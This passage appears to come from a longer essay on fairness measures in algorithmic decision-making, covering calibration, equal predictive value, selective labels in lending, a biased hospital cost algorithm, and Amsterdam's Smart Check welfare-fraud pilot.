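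The cut-off is better evidence of how much someone cares about a group, because it reflects how they weigh one kind of error against the other. If a bank refused people with a default risk above 30% in one group and above 20% in another, it would be giving the second group's interests less weight, unless there were some other explanation. Hedden's program uses the same cut-off in both rooms, so it passes this test. Babic and Johnson King can therefore keep their view of fairness and treat the ratio as a reason to look at the cut-offs.

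Using the same cut-off for every group treats them with equal care only if the scores are equally reliable for each. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, give the example of managers whose bias lowers the appraisal scores of everyone in one group by about the same amount. An employer who then requires the same score from all applicants demands more ability from that group. To know whether it is treating people equally, the employer has to know what a score means for each group, which calibration is supposed to guarantee.

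### What one person's score means

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration can't guarantee that a score means the same thing for everyone, because each person belongs to many groups. In Hu's invented example, Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a risk score of 8 out of 10. Among white people, Black people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds with that score, the predicted outcome occurs in 80% of each group, so the scores are calibrated for race and age. But it occurs in 92.5% of men with that score, 67.5% of women and 70% of 20-year-old white women.

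Emily's risk could be 80%, 67.5% or 70%, depending on which group we compare her with. This is the reference class problem, which philosophers have discussed since the nineteenth century. Some people defend calibration by claiming that a score "means the same thing" for everyone. Hu says they have assumed a solution to the reference class problem without giving one. They usually miss the problem because their examples describe people by a single trait, such as the room they are in. Anyone who had a method for finding the right group for each person could look up that person's risk directly and wouldn't need calibration to interpret the score.

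Adding more groups helps up to a point. Checking Emily's program for sex as well as race and age would reveal the problem, and her score could come down to 7. Computer scientists call this approach multicalibration when it covers many groups at once. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that making predictions about many people can reduce the problem efficiently, although statistics alone can't solve it for one individual. Hu would reply that an imperfect program is always miscalibrated for some groups.

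A defender of calibration could give up the claim about what Emily's score means and say only that a calibrated score doesn't systematically overstate the risk of one race. That is still worth checking, but it is a much weaker claim than the one that made calibration seem special, and someone must decide which groups to check. Loi and colleagues do this explicitly by limiting their principle to socially salient groups.

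### Hinsch's defence of equal predictive value

In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) defends equal predictive value as the only formal test of whether a procedure treats people equally. Hinsch argued for a measure based on error rates in 2023 but now considers that a mistake.

The argument starts from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that we should use all the available evidence when we estimate a probability. A bank that refuses someone a loan knows that it has refused her but not whether she would have repaid. A false positive rate is calculated among people who would have repaid, so it assumes the fact the bank doesn't know and leaves out the refusal. The better estimate of the risk of a mistaken refusal is therefore the share of refused people who would have repaid. In the loan example this share is 40% in both groups, so the bank passes Hinsch's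 test.

Sometimes the person being judged knows more than the people judging him. Hinsch's example is an airline passenger who knows he isn't carrying a bomb. Security staff can't be expected to treat him based on what only he knows. Hinsch considers this a special case. Neither a loan applicant nor the bank knows for certain whether the applicant will repay, and the bank may be better placed to estimate the likelihood. Hinsch argues that if predictive values are equal, unequal error rates only reflect the groups' different base rates.

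Hinsch treats the bank's refusal of the 24 reliable applicants in group B as a question of distributive justice. The burdens that a system places on people must be in proportion to what it achieves and fit with a just distribution across society. A system can pass the test of equal treatment and still fail these two requirements.

One practical reason to want a single official measure is that if several measures are equally good, companies can choose whichever is cheapest to satisfy, which Hinsch calls "fairness shopping". But this reason doesn't show which measure to make official.

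Hedden's rooms are a problem for this view, because the program seems entirely fair even though its predictive values there are 75% and 60%. Hinsch would allow small differences, but a difference of fifteen points isn't small. Hu's argument also applies. Hinsch thinks that people, not groups, have moral claims, and wants equal predictive values across all demographic groups. If any set of people can count as a group, only a perfect program could have equal predictive values for every group.

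Carnap's principle of total evidence also supports looking at each person's own score, which is more specific than predictive value. Suppose the bank refuses one applicant with a default risk of 31% and another with a risk of 95%. The first refusal has a 69% chance of being a mistake and the second a 5% chance. Predictive value averages the two, although the bank knows each applicant's risk. Using individual scores, however, brings us back to calibration and its difficulties.

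Loi and colleagues can also reply that Hinsch answers a different question. Carnap's principle concerns what a bank should believe about a particular applicant. Someone choosing a lending rule wants to know how it will treat reliable people in each group, and can prefer a rule that treats them equally without knowing who they are.

Hedden's argument is the most damaging of these because it shows that a gap in almost any measure can have an innocent cause. It doesn't refute calibration, but it leaves it as only a modest check on one kind of error. Equal error rates still matter to anyone who believes that reliable borrowers have a claim to a loan, because the gap in the bank's case is between ethnic groups and nobody has shown that its cause is innocent.

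### Sharing out the departures from justice

A system can pass any of these tests and still allocate things badly. In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) explain this by distinguishing fairness measures from theories of justice. A theory of justice specifies what each individual should get. Real systems always depart from it, and a fairness measure shows how those departures are spread between groups, without describing a just distribution itself.

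In one example, a teacher marks students who all deserve a B. The teacher gives a C to everyone in one small group and a B to everyone else. Most students get the right grade, so the results as a whole are close to just, but every mistake harms the same group. In another example, a bank clerk decides loans by tossing a coin. Neither group of applicants does better than the other, but the clerk refuses half of the people who would repay.

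The coin would satisfy equalized odds on average for the 200 applicants in the earlier example, but it would make about 100 mistaken decisions, compared with the bank's 44. Hertweck and colleagues therefore want designers to measure both how far the results are from the just distribution and how evenly the departures fall. When improving one makes the other worse, they say, the balance between them is a moral question. One possible answer, based on the priority Rawls gave to fair opportunity, is to discard every system that spreads its mistakes unfairly and then choose the most just of those that remain.

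This account also explains why a designer needs a theory of justice to choose a measure. If justice requires everyone to have enough medicine to recover, the departures are the people who have too little, and a fair system would leave the same share of each group with too little. If justice requires equal amounts, someone who has more than enough can also be a departure.

### When designers optimise for a measure

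Designers often program a system to achieve a particular score on a fairness measure. Weerts and colleagues warn that this is subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A gap in error rates may show that a bank is treating reliable applicants in one group badly, but there are many ways to close the gap, and some don't help those applicants.

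A widely cited method published by Hardt, Price and Srebro in 2016 equalises error rates between groups by setting a different cut-off for each group and, where that isn't enough, deciding some cases at random. If a program is less accurate for one group, the method can't make it more accurate. It can only equalise the errors by making worse decisions about the other group, which philosophers call levelling down.

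In the loan example, the bank could satisfy equalized odds by becoming stricter with group A until it lent to 60% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would default, the same rates as in group B. It would then make 50 loans to group A instead of 80. Six people would avoid a default, but 24 people who would have repaid would be denied loans, and nobody in group B would benefit.

Weerts and colleagues point out that the result can differ when places are limited. If an employer can interview only twenty people, rejecting someone from one group makes room for someone from another, and there may be good reasons to do that after a history of injustice. By contrast, making a medical test less accurate for one group doesn't make it more accurate for the other.

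Targeting statistical parity can harm the people it is meant to help. To lend to 80% of group B, the bank would have to lend to 40 people it now refuses. If it cannot tell which of them are likely to repay, about 16 will repay and 24 will default. *Measuring the right thing* describes simulations by Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) in which equal lending rates could leave a disadvantaged group worse off for this reason.

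Weerts and colleagues also argue that parity makes sense as a measure if the groups have equal potential, injustice has produced the difference between them, and the decision benefits everyone who receives it. A job interview may meet the last condition, but a loan or a treatment with severe side effects doesn't. If poor nutrition has made a disease more common in one group, a clinic that treated both groups at the same rate would leave more of that group's sick members untreated.

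### Guides for choosing a measure

Several researchers have tried to show designers how to choose the right measure based on the context of a decision. In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose two steps. First, the designer takes a broad concept such as fairness, asks what purpose it serves in the setting, and chooses the more specific conception that best serves that purpose. Second, the designer works out what that conception makes important and finds a way to measure it.

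Their example of a bank uses Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the worst-off. According to the simulations, the costliest result for an applicant is a loan she can't repay, so the bank should compare, across groups, the share of people who would default that it lends to. If equalising this share doesn't also improve the worst-off group's finances, the bank should aim to improve those finances directly.

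In the earlier example, the bank lent to 40% of group A's future defaulters and 10% of group B's. A designer who counts a loan to a future defaulter as a harm will conclude that group A has grounds for complaint, while one who counts it as a benefit will conclude that group B does. Evidence about how default affects people can help to settle whether such a loan is a harm, but not whether the bank should judge a loan by its effect on the borrower or leave that judgement to her.

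In insurance, what counts as a fair premium depends on which risks and costs people share. If they share the costs of bad luck only with others who face similar risks, those who pay the same premium should have the same expected claims, which is a form of equal predictive value. If they also share the differences in risk, as in many health systems, everyone should pay the same. The guide gives a clear answer once someone has chosen between these two kinds of solidarity.

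Buijsman and Veluwenkamp expect the purpose of a concept to help people choose between conceptions of it. They suggest that the purpose of fairness is to promote social harmony and trust, but a healthy driver and a chronically ill patient could both appeal to harmony and trust in support of different insurance premiums. They concede that the choice will remain difficult in practice. They also note that the argument from Rawls relies on his influence without defending his theory.

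A guide of this kind still removes some choices. A bank that says it wants to protect its poorest customers from debt can't report only its overall approval rates, which don't show who defaulted. People who disagree about the measure can trace the disagreement to its source, and may find that they differ only about the facts. But a company free to choose its conception can pick a convenient one, much as Hinsch feared it would pick a convenient measure.

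Buijsman and Veluwenkamp advise organisations to state which conception they have adopted and why. Weerts and colleagues want similar openness about the moral reasoning behind design choices, which organisations often treat as technical and leave to their engineers.

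## Facts that are missing when the standard is set

A hospital, its patients and its engineers can all agree on what patients are owed and which measure to use, and still set the wrong standard, because they have to apply the measure to recorded facts. Some of the facts they need are hard to record, and others don't exist until the system is in use.

### A program that predicted cost instead of need

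American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. This care is expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to help choose who gets it. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used program at a large academic hospital, using its scores from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The program predicted a patient's medical costs for a year from their insurance claims the year before, without using their race. The hospital automatically put patients with the top 3% of scores forward for extra care, and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

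The researchers compared the scores with the patients' diagnoses, laboratory results and later costs. The program predicted cost about equally well for both races. At the median score, for example, Black patients cost $5,147 the following year and white patients $4,995. But at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that this is partly because Black patients find it harder to get care and have less reason to trust doctors.

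An auditor who checked only whether the scores were calibrated for cost would have found almost nothing wrong. The bias came from the label, because the hospital wanted to find the patients who most needed care, but the program predicted which ones would cost the most.

To estimate how much this affected selection, the researchers ran a simulation. They compared the white patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it, swapped them if the Black patient was sicker, and repeated this until the two were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

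A corrected program would probably not raise the share of Black patients to 46.5%, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a program can only predict. When the researchers trained new programs on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% if the program was trained to predict cost, and 26.7% if it was trained to predict the number of chronic illnesses that flared up that year.

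Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. The program's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients, confirmed the bias, and worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost. The new label reduced the number of extra chronic illnesses among Black patients, compared with white patients who had the same scores, from 48,772 to 7,758.

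Even a count of chronic illnesses measures need only indirectly. An illness enters the record when a doctor diagnoses it, so people who rarely see a doctor may look healthier than they are. Even a complete record wouldn't show who would gain most from extra care. Hospitals assume that the sickest patients would, but some of them may have illnesses that extra appointments can't improve.

### Borrowers whose repayment nobody sees

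The hospital had at least some record of the health of patients it didn't select. A bank learns whether someone will repay a loan only if it makes the loan, which computer scientists call the selective labels problem. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) expresses it with a decision D, which is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal, and an outcome Y:

Y = 0 or 1 if D = 1, and Y is missing if D = 0

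In the earlier example of a bank with 100 applicants from each of two ethnic groups, the numbers included how the refused applicants would have behaved. The bank's own records would look like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Got a loan and repaid | 72 | 36 |
| Got a loan and defaulted | 8 | 4 |
| Refused, would have repaid | ? | ? |
| Refused, would have defaulted | ? | ? |
| All refused | 20 | 60 |

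The bank knows that 90% of its borrowers in each group repaid, but not whether reliable applicants in the two groups had the same chance of a loan, which equalized odds requires. If all 20 people it refused in group A would have defaulted, it lent to every reliable applicant in that group. If they would all have repaid, it lent to 72 out of 92, or 78%. For group B, the figure could be anywhere from 38% to 100%. The true figures in the example were 90% for group A and 60% for group B, but the bank's records are also consistent with group B having the higher figure.

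The missing outcomes can greatly outnumber the recorded ones. LendingClub, an American online lender, issued 53,367 loans in 2012 and rejected 337,277 applications, according to *Hidden Tails* (2026). Borrowers defaulted on 16% of the loans. If LendingClub had approved every application, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2%, if all the rejected applicants had repaid, to 89%, if they had all defaulted. Both extremes are implausible, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about how many rejected applicants would have repaid, which LendingClub could not observe.

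Courts have the same problem, because they can't see whether a defendant they detained would have committed a crime if released. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) adds the example of child welfare agencies, which learn whether a child ends up in foster care only in the cases they investigate.

### What the remedies assume

The simplest remedy is to train and test the model on borrowers alone. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) points out that this treats borrowers as the whole population of interest. But if the bank had any success in choosing reliable people, its borrowers are not typical of its applicants.

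Lenders also use methods called reject inference to fill in the missing outcomes. They may give extra weight to borrowers who resemble the people refused, or assume that a pattern found among borrowers continues among riskier applicants. Either way, they usually assume that a borrower and a refused applicant with the same recorded details would be equally likely to repay. This is wrong if loan officers noticed something that isn't in the file, such as that an applicant seemed confused about the terms. Crook and Banasik tested such an assumption in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions, according to the literature review in *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026).

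De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even if the file contains everything the officers knew. If officers always refused people without a bank account, for example, the data include no such borrowers to give extra weight to. They propose that where experts reliably make the same decision, the designer should fill in the outcome that decision implies. This assumes that experts who agree are right, but officers who share a prejudice will also agree.

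Disagreement between officers can also be useful, because the borrowers whom only lenient officers accept show how some of the applicants rejected by strict officers would have behaved. This works only if strict and lenient officers see similar applicants, and it gives no information about people whom every officer refuses.

A lender can learn some of the missing outcomes by making loans it would normally refuse. *Expanding Credit Access* describes an experiment in which a South African lender encouraged its loan officers to approve randomly chosen applicants it had narrowly rejected. Researchers later surveyed the applicants' households and found that the loans had benefited borrowers on a wide range of economic and well-being measures. They also found some evidence that the lender profited from these loans. But the experiment covered only people near the cut-off. To learn about much riskier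 applicants, a lender would have to make loans that many of them couldn't repay. A court would similarly have to release defendants it considered dangerous in order to see how they behaved.

### When a loan changes the borrower

A bank that somehow knew every applicant's chance of repaying would still need to know what its loans do to people. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a simple model of this. A borrower's credit score rises by 75 points if she repays and falls by 150 if she defaults. If her chance of repaying is ρ, the average change she can expect is

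75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

This is zero when ρ is 2/3. A loan to someone with a lower chance of repaying will, on average, make it harder for them to borrow again.

In one version of the model, the bank loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan, so it breaks even on average when the chance of repayment is 80%. If it cares only about profit, it lends only to people whose scores can be expected to rise. But it also refuses people with repayment chances between 67% and 80%, whose scores could be expected to rise if they got loans, so a rule that made it lend a little more could help them.

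A rule that makes the bank lend much more can do harm. Suppose a disadvantaged group has 100 members, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying and 80 have a 50% chance. Without the rule, the bank lends only to the 20. Their credit scores rise by an average of 52.5 points, which raises the group's average by 10.5 points. Each loan to someone with a 50% chance lowers that person's score by an average of 37.5 points.

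| Share of the group that gets a loan | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 |
| 40% | +3.0 |
| 60% | −4.5 |

If the bank lends to 60% of a larger, more prosperous group, a rule requiring equal lending rates could put the disadvantaged group in the last row. The bank could avoid this by lending to fewer people in the larger group, but it may prefer to accept losses on a few dozen risky loans to keep hundreds of profitable ones.

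Liu and colleagues found this effect when they applied their model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with Black people making up 18% of the simulated population. Equal lending rates lowered the Black group's average score. When they assumed that the bank lost ten times as much on a default as it gained on a repaid loan, equal lending rates no longer lowered it, because the bank then needed a 91% chance of repayment to break even and was more cautious with everyone. A designer who wanted to help Black borrowers would therefore have to know the bank's profit margins as well as the applicants' risks.

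Another rule required the bank to lend to the same share of people who would repay in each group. It did no harm in either simulation, but Liu and colleagues prove that it can do harm under other conditions, and that it can even lead a bank to lend less to a disadvantaged group than it would with no rule. They suggest that a bank could instead directly maximise the group's average score while limiting lost profit, but this requires an accurate model of how loans affect people.

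Such a model is hard to get. Liu and colleagues chose the figures of 75 and 150 themselves. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a simulation in which a score moves up or down by one step, so the break-even chance of repaying is 1/2. Someone with a 60% chance of repaying can expect to gain from a loan in this simulation but to lose 15 points in Liu and colleagues' model. They also assume that a refusal doesn't affect a person's score, but *FairSense* (2025) points out that people who are refused may apply elsewhere, and that repeated applications can lower their scores further.

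Liu and colleagues followed borrowers through only one round of lending. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulated lending under different assumptions and found that equal lending rates temporarily harmed the advantaged group but eventually left both groups better off.

### Trials with real borrowers

*Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Nigeria with a company that makes small, short-term loans through a phone app. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Providing Digital Loans to Assess their Impact on the Welfare of Users in Nigeria*, the company approved a random half of new applicants regardless of credit score and applied its usual threshold to the rest. People who got a loan only because of the experiment reported substantially higher well-being about three months later. The researchers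 found no significant effect on other measures of welfare, and an earlier version of the paper ruled out large short-term effects in either direction.

This is a reason not to assume that lending to people below a bank's threshold harms them. But the loans were small, with first offers of about $3 to $36 under the usual rules, and three months may be too short to see the consequences of a default.

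An American trial tested something closer to the model's mechanism. Credit-builder loans are meant to raise credit scores, and borrowers usually get the money only after making the payments. Innovations for Poverty Action reports that the loans had no effect on scores on average, but that after six months they had raised scores by 15 points for people with little other borrowing and lowered them by 17 points for people with a lot. A designer who looked only at the average, as Liu and colleagues do for each group, would have concluded that the loans made no difference.

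CGAP's *Opening the Black Box on the Impact of Inclusive Credit* (2026) reviews 405 studies of lending to poorer people. It examines which borrowers and loan designs lead to benefits, and under what conditions, rather than whether credit works. None of the three trials tested a fairness measure, so they can't show whether equal lending rates would help a disadvantaged group. They suggest the answer would depend on the kind of loan and the borrowers' other debts.

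### Conflicts between measures that may not last

Changes in people can also make a fairness measure work better than it first appears to. Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, model two groups of workers with the same natural abilities but different reputations. A group's reputation is the share of its members who do well at work. In the model, a poor reputation makes education more expensive for the group's members, so fewer of them become qualified and the reputation stays poor.

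Hu and Chen add a rule that firms must hire each group for entry-level jobs in proportion to its share of the population, but can hire whoever has the best record at later stages. At first, the rule conflicts with treating applicants alike, because firms have to accept people from the disadvantaged group with less education than some people they reject from the other group. But as more members of the disadvantaged group enter skilled work and do well, the group's reputation improves, education gets cheaper for its next generation, and more of them qualify. The groups eventually become equal, and firms would then hire in the same proportions without the rule.

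If base rates became equal, the common fairness measures would also no longer have to conflict, but a designer who tested Hu and Chen's rule in its first year would see only the conflict.

Hu and Chen also compare this result with what happens if firms ignore group membership from the start. Their rule leaves some people better off and nobody worse off in the long run, but only if firms want more skilled workers than they can find. If skilled jobs are scarce, some members of the advantaged group may lose places they would otherwise have had. These conclusions come from a model and depend on its assumption about how reputation affects the cost of education. The model doesn't predict how many years the change would take, which matters to anyone firms turn away in the meantime.

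### When only some employers comply

Hu and Chen assume that every firm follows the rule. In *Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance*, Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) simulated a market in which some firms don't. Each round, 1,250 new applicants arrive and 50 employers hire ten people each. Applicants in group B have slightly lower scores on average, and the model doesn't specify why. Employers who don't comply hire the applicants with the highest scores, so if nobody complies, group B's members are about three quarters as likely as other applicants to get a job. Employers who comply hire group B in proportion to its share of all applicants in the market.

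If applicants chose employers at random, each additional employer who complied would move the market the same distance toward parity. But when applicants learn where people like them get hired, members of group B start applying to the employers who comply, and members of group A apply to the others. The compliant employers hire a fixed proportion from group B, so they can't take all the extra applicants. The other employers hire even fewer people from group B because fewer apply.

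When group B was a quarter of the population, compliance by 80% of employers produced only about half of the possible improvement. When group B was half of the population, 80% compliance produced no improvement, and all of the gain came when the last 20% of employers complied.

Dai and colleagues also tried a rule that required employers to match the make-up of their own applicants. When group B was a quarter of the population, the market reached parity once about 30% of employers complied. But group B then applied almost entirely to those employers, and the rest had no workers from group B. Hiring figures for the whole market would not have shown this segregation.

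Dai and colleagues warn that their model isn't a realistic picture of a labour market and doesn't support specific policies. Real applicants know less about employers' habits and have other reasons to prefer one job to another. But the model shows how an employer could choose a reasonable measure, apply it correctly, and still be unable to predict the result without knowing what its competitors will do.

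### What monitoring can correct

Designers may reply that they don't need all these facts at the start, because they can watch what happens and revise the standard. The hospital program supports this reply, since researchers found a bias that its makers hadn't noticed, and a new label removed most of it in tests. Simulations like those in *FairSense* can also show designers, before launch, which conditions would make an initially fair system unfair.

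This reply works best when someone can observe a better measure of what matters. The researchers could correct the hospital's label because the medical records contained diagnoses as well as costs. A bank that monitors its borrowers closely still won't learn how the people it refused would have behaved. It has to lend to some of them or rely on one of the remedies' assumptions.

Monitoring can also confirm a prediction that made itself true. Suppose a bank predicts that 40% of borrowers in a district will default, and charges them such high interest that 40% do. At a lower rate, only 15% might have defaulted, but the bank's records will show that its prediction was right. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that predictions can influence outcomes in this way and stay perfectly calibrated, even across many groups, while the result is much worse than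 it could have been. The bank would discover its mistake only by charging some borrowers less. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) likewise proposes using interventions to test whether predictions affect outcomes.

Retraining a model on newer data doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because people may respond to the new model too. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of navigation software that recommends the fastest route, which then becomes congested because so many drivers take it. Each retraining can lead to the same problem, and people have to live with a poor model in the meantime. *Actions Have Consequences* describes earlier research in which people relied too heavily on a model, and retraining it on the resulting data increased its false positives.

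An organisation that monitors only itself can misread its results. In the simulation by Dai and colleagues, applicants moved between compliant and non-compliant employers, so an auditor who later compared employers' hiring rates for each group of applicants could conclude that both kinds of employer were behaving similarly. The auditor would need data from the whole market, which a single employer doesn't have.

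Slow effects are the hardest to correct for. Liu and colleagues note that over long periods, changes in the economy may affect borrowers more than a bank's lending rule does. If a group's credit scores fall for five years, the bank can't tell whether its rule caused the decline unless it can compare the group with a similar one. A pilot like Amsterdam's test of a program that screened welfare applications can reveal some problems early, but it would end long before the kind of change Hu and Chen describe. Elster took limits like these as a reason to rely on fair procedures instead of trying to predict the best outcome.

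## A city that fixed its standard and tested it

In 2019, welfare officials in Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a program to pick out the benefit applications that needed investigating. They chose a fairness measure in advance, tested the program on past applications, corrected it, and then tried it on live ones. They also let journalists examine the results. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that city staff ran the reporters' tests themselves because privacy law prevented them from sharing applicants' data.

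### What the city wanted

Amsterdam had reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits, and over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

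The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a larger share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and do better than its caseworkers. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the purpose was more to keep people out of debt than to catch fraudsters, since anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess. The city expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

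Investigations can harm applicants even when they find nothing, which happens more than half the time. Officials can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes, and payments may arrive late.

Smart Check used 15 features of an application, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It didn't use gender, nationality or age, and its designers tried to leave out substitutes for them, such as postal codes. The program turned the features into a risk score and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and a third decided whether the applicant got benefits.

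The designers trained the program on about 3,400 past investigations. The label was whether staff had found the case "investigation worthy", and the city admitted that this was open to interpretation.

In late 2021 the team presented its plan to the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups who advised the city. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop. It objected to treating age as a sign of risk and to the lack of democratic control. It also thought processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The designers removed age and some other features but carried on. This addressed the objection to particular features, but no fairness measure could have answered the council's objection to having such a program at all.

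### Why the city chose false positive share

The city decided that a fair program would have the same false positive share in every group, so if it wrongly flagged 10% of all Dutch applicants, it should wrongly flag 10% of all non-Dutch applicants. The city reasoned that an unjustified investigation is a burden that groups should bear equally. It rejected a measure based on how often flags were wrong because it thought this focused too narrowly on the program's efficiency. Hinsch, who defends equal predictive value as the test of equal treatment, would have disagreed.

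*The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) contains a decision tree for choosing a fairness measure. For a program that could hurt the people it selects, the tree offers three ways to compare groups: by the share of wrongful flags among everyone in the group, among the people flagged, or among the people who did nothing wrong. The city chose the first.

The handbook gives a practical reason for this choice. To calculate a false positive share, the city needs to know only how many people it wrongly flagged and how many are in the group. To calculate a false positive rate, it also needs to know how many of the people it didn't flag had nothing wrong with their applications, and it can't find that out without investigating them.

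But before designers reach any of these measures in the tree, they have to decide whether they trust the labels. If they don't, the tree leads to a different approach, which tests whether the decision about a person would change if that person belonged to another group. Amsterdam doubted its labels but still used a measure of error. A false positive in its tests was a flag that staff disagreed with, so the measure could be only as reliable as their judgement.

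### Who the first model wronged

The city ran its first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrong among those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
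| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and by the false positive rate they were 70% more likely. But flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong, so someone who cares about the reliability of flags would say the program wronged Dutch applicants.

The measures disagree largely because the groups had different base rates, which we can work out from the table. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of a group whose applications were not worth investigating. This is 40% for non-Dutch applicants and 53% for Dutch ones, so the base rates were about 60% and 47%. By Chouldechova's identity, this difference would have made the false positive rate about two thirds higher for non-Dutch applicants even if flags had been equally reliable and the program had missed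 the same proportion of applications worth investigating in both groups.

Lowering the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.70%, the same as the Dutch share, would have satisfied the city's measure. But only 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, so the program would still have flagged 34% of that 40%, compared with 26% of Dutch applicants who had nothing to investigate. A non-Dutch applicant with a faultless application would have been more likely to be flagged because other people in her group had made more mistakes. If the aim is to protect people who did nothing wrong, the false positive rate is a better measure. It also fits the principle of Loi and colleagues, if having something to investigate is what justifies an investigation.

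These base rates describe the cases in the test, as judged by staff. They aren't evidence that 60% of all non-Dutch applicants make mistakes.

### A correction that passed its test

The first model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers and found the opposite pattern, as they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch people.

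The team tried to correct the bias against migrants by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. In the standard version of this method, each case gets the weight

(number of such cases expected if label and group were unrelated) / (actual number)

For example, suppose staff found 300 of 500 non-Western cases and 200 of 500 Western cases worth investigating. If nationality made no difference, there would be 250 in each group. Each of the 300 therefore counts as 0.83 of a case, and each of the 200 counts as 1.25. Among the cases not worth investigating, each non-Western case counts as 1.25 and each Western case as 0.83. The model then learns from data in which half of each group appears worth investigating.

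After the change, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. Internal tests also suggested that the program was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city announced in the national register that the program treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

Reweighting can do hidden harm, however. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) found that, in 3,000 simulated datasets, it narrowed the gap in missed cases partly by missing more people in the group with the higher base rate. When that group was a minority, these extra misses accounted for about three quarters of the apparent improvement, while overall accuracy hardly changed. In Amsterdam, a missed case could mean that someone was overpaid and later had to repay the money. The correction may therefore have spared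 some migrants a needless investigation while letting others run into debt, which the city particularly wanted to prevent. This assumes that the labels were accurate; if staff had been too ready to find fault with migrants' applications, reweighting would have partly corrected their mistake.

The team also corrected for only one characteristic. Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and that reweighting widened the gap. A city spokesperson said the city hadn't looked at whether applicants had children.

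Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that removing the bias against migrants as a whole would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. But the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

### Whether one gain had to cost another

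Reweighting also widened the gap in how often flags were wrong. Lighthouse Reports calls this mathematically guaranteed, and concludes that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". This overstates the theorem, which rules out satisfying all the measures exactly but doesn't rule out improving one without worsening another.

Amsterdam's first model was far from the mathematical limit. Under the rule Smola and Smola derived, the gap in flagging plus the larger gap in error rates had to total at least 2.4 percentage points, given the base rates and the model's accuracy. The actual total was 36.5 points, so there was plenty of room to reduce both. The limit is low partly because the model did little to separate cases worth investigating from the rest. Among Dutch applicants, it flagged 44% of the cases worth investigating and 26% of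 the others.

The gap in false positive rates didn't have to grow either. If the program had caught the same share of faulty applications in both groups, with its flags as reliable as before, the gap would have narrowed. The theorem doesn't show whether the city's designers could have built such a program.

Lighthouse Reports also sometimes calls the city's target the false positive rate, but it was the false positive share. Equal shares would have left the rates unequal.

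### The live pilot

Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 incoming applications from June to August 2023, though the city says the pilot began in April. This time, a flag could lead to a real investigation.

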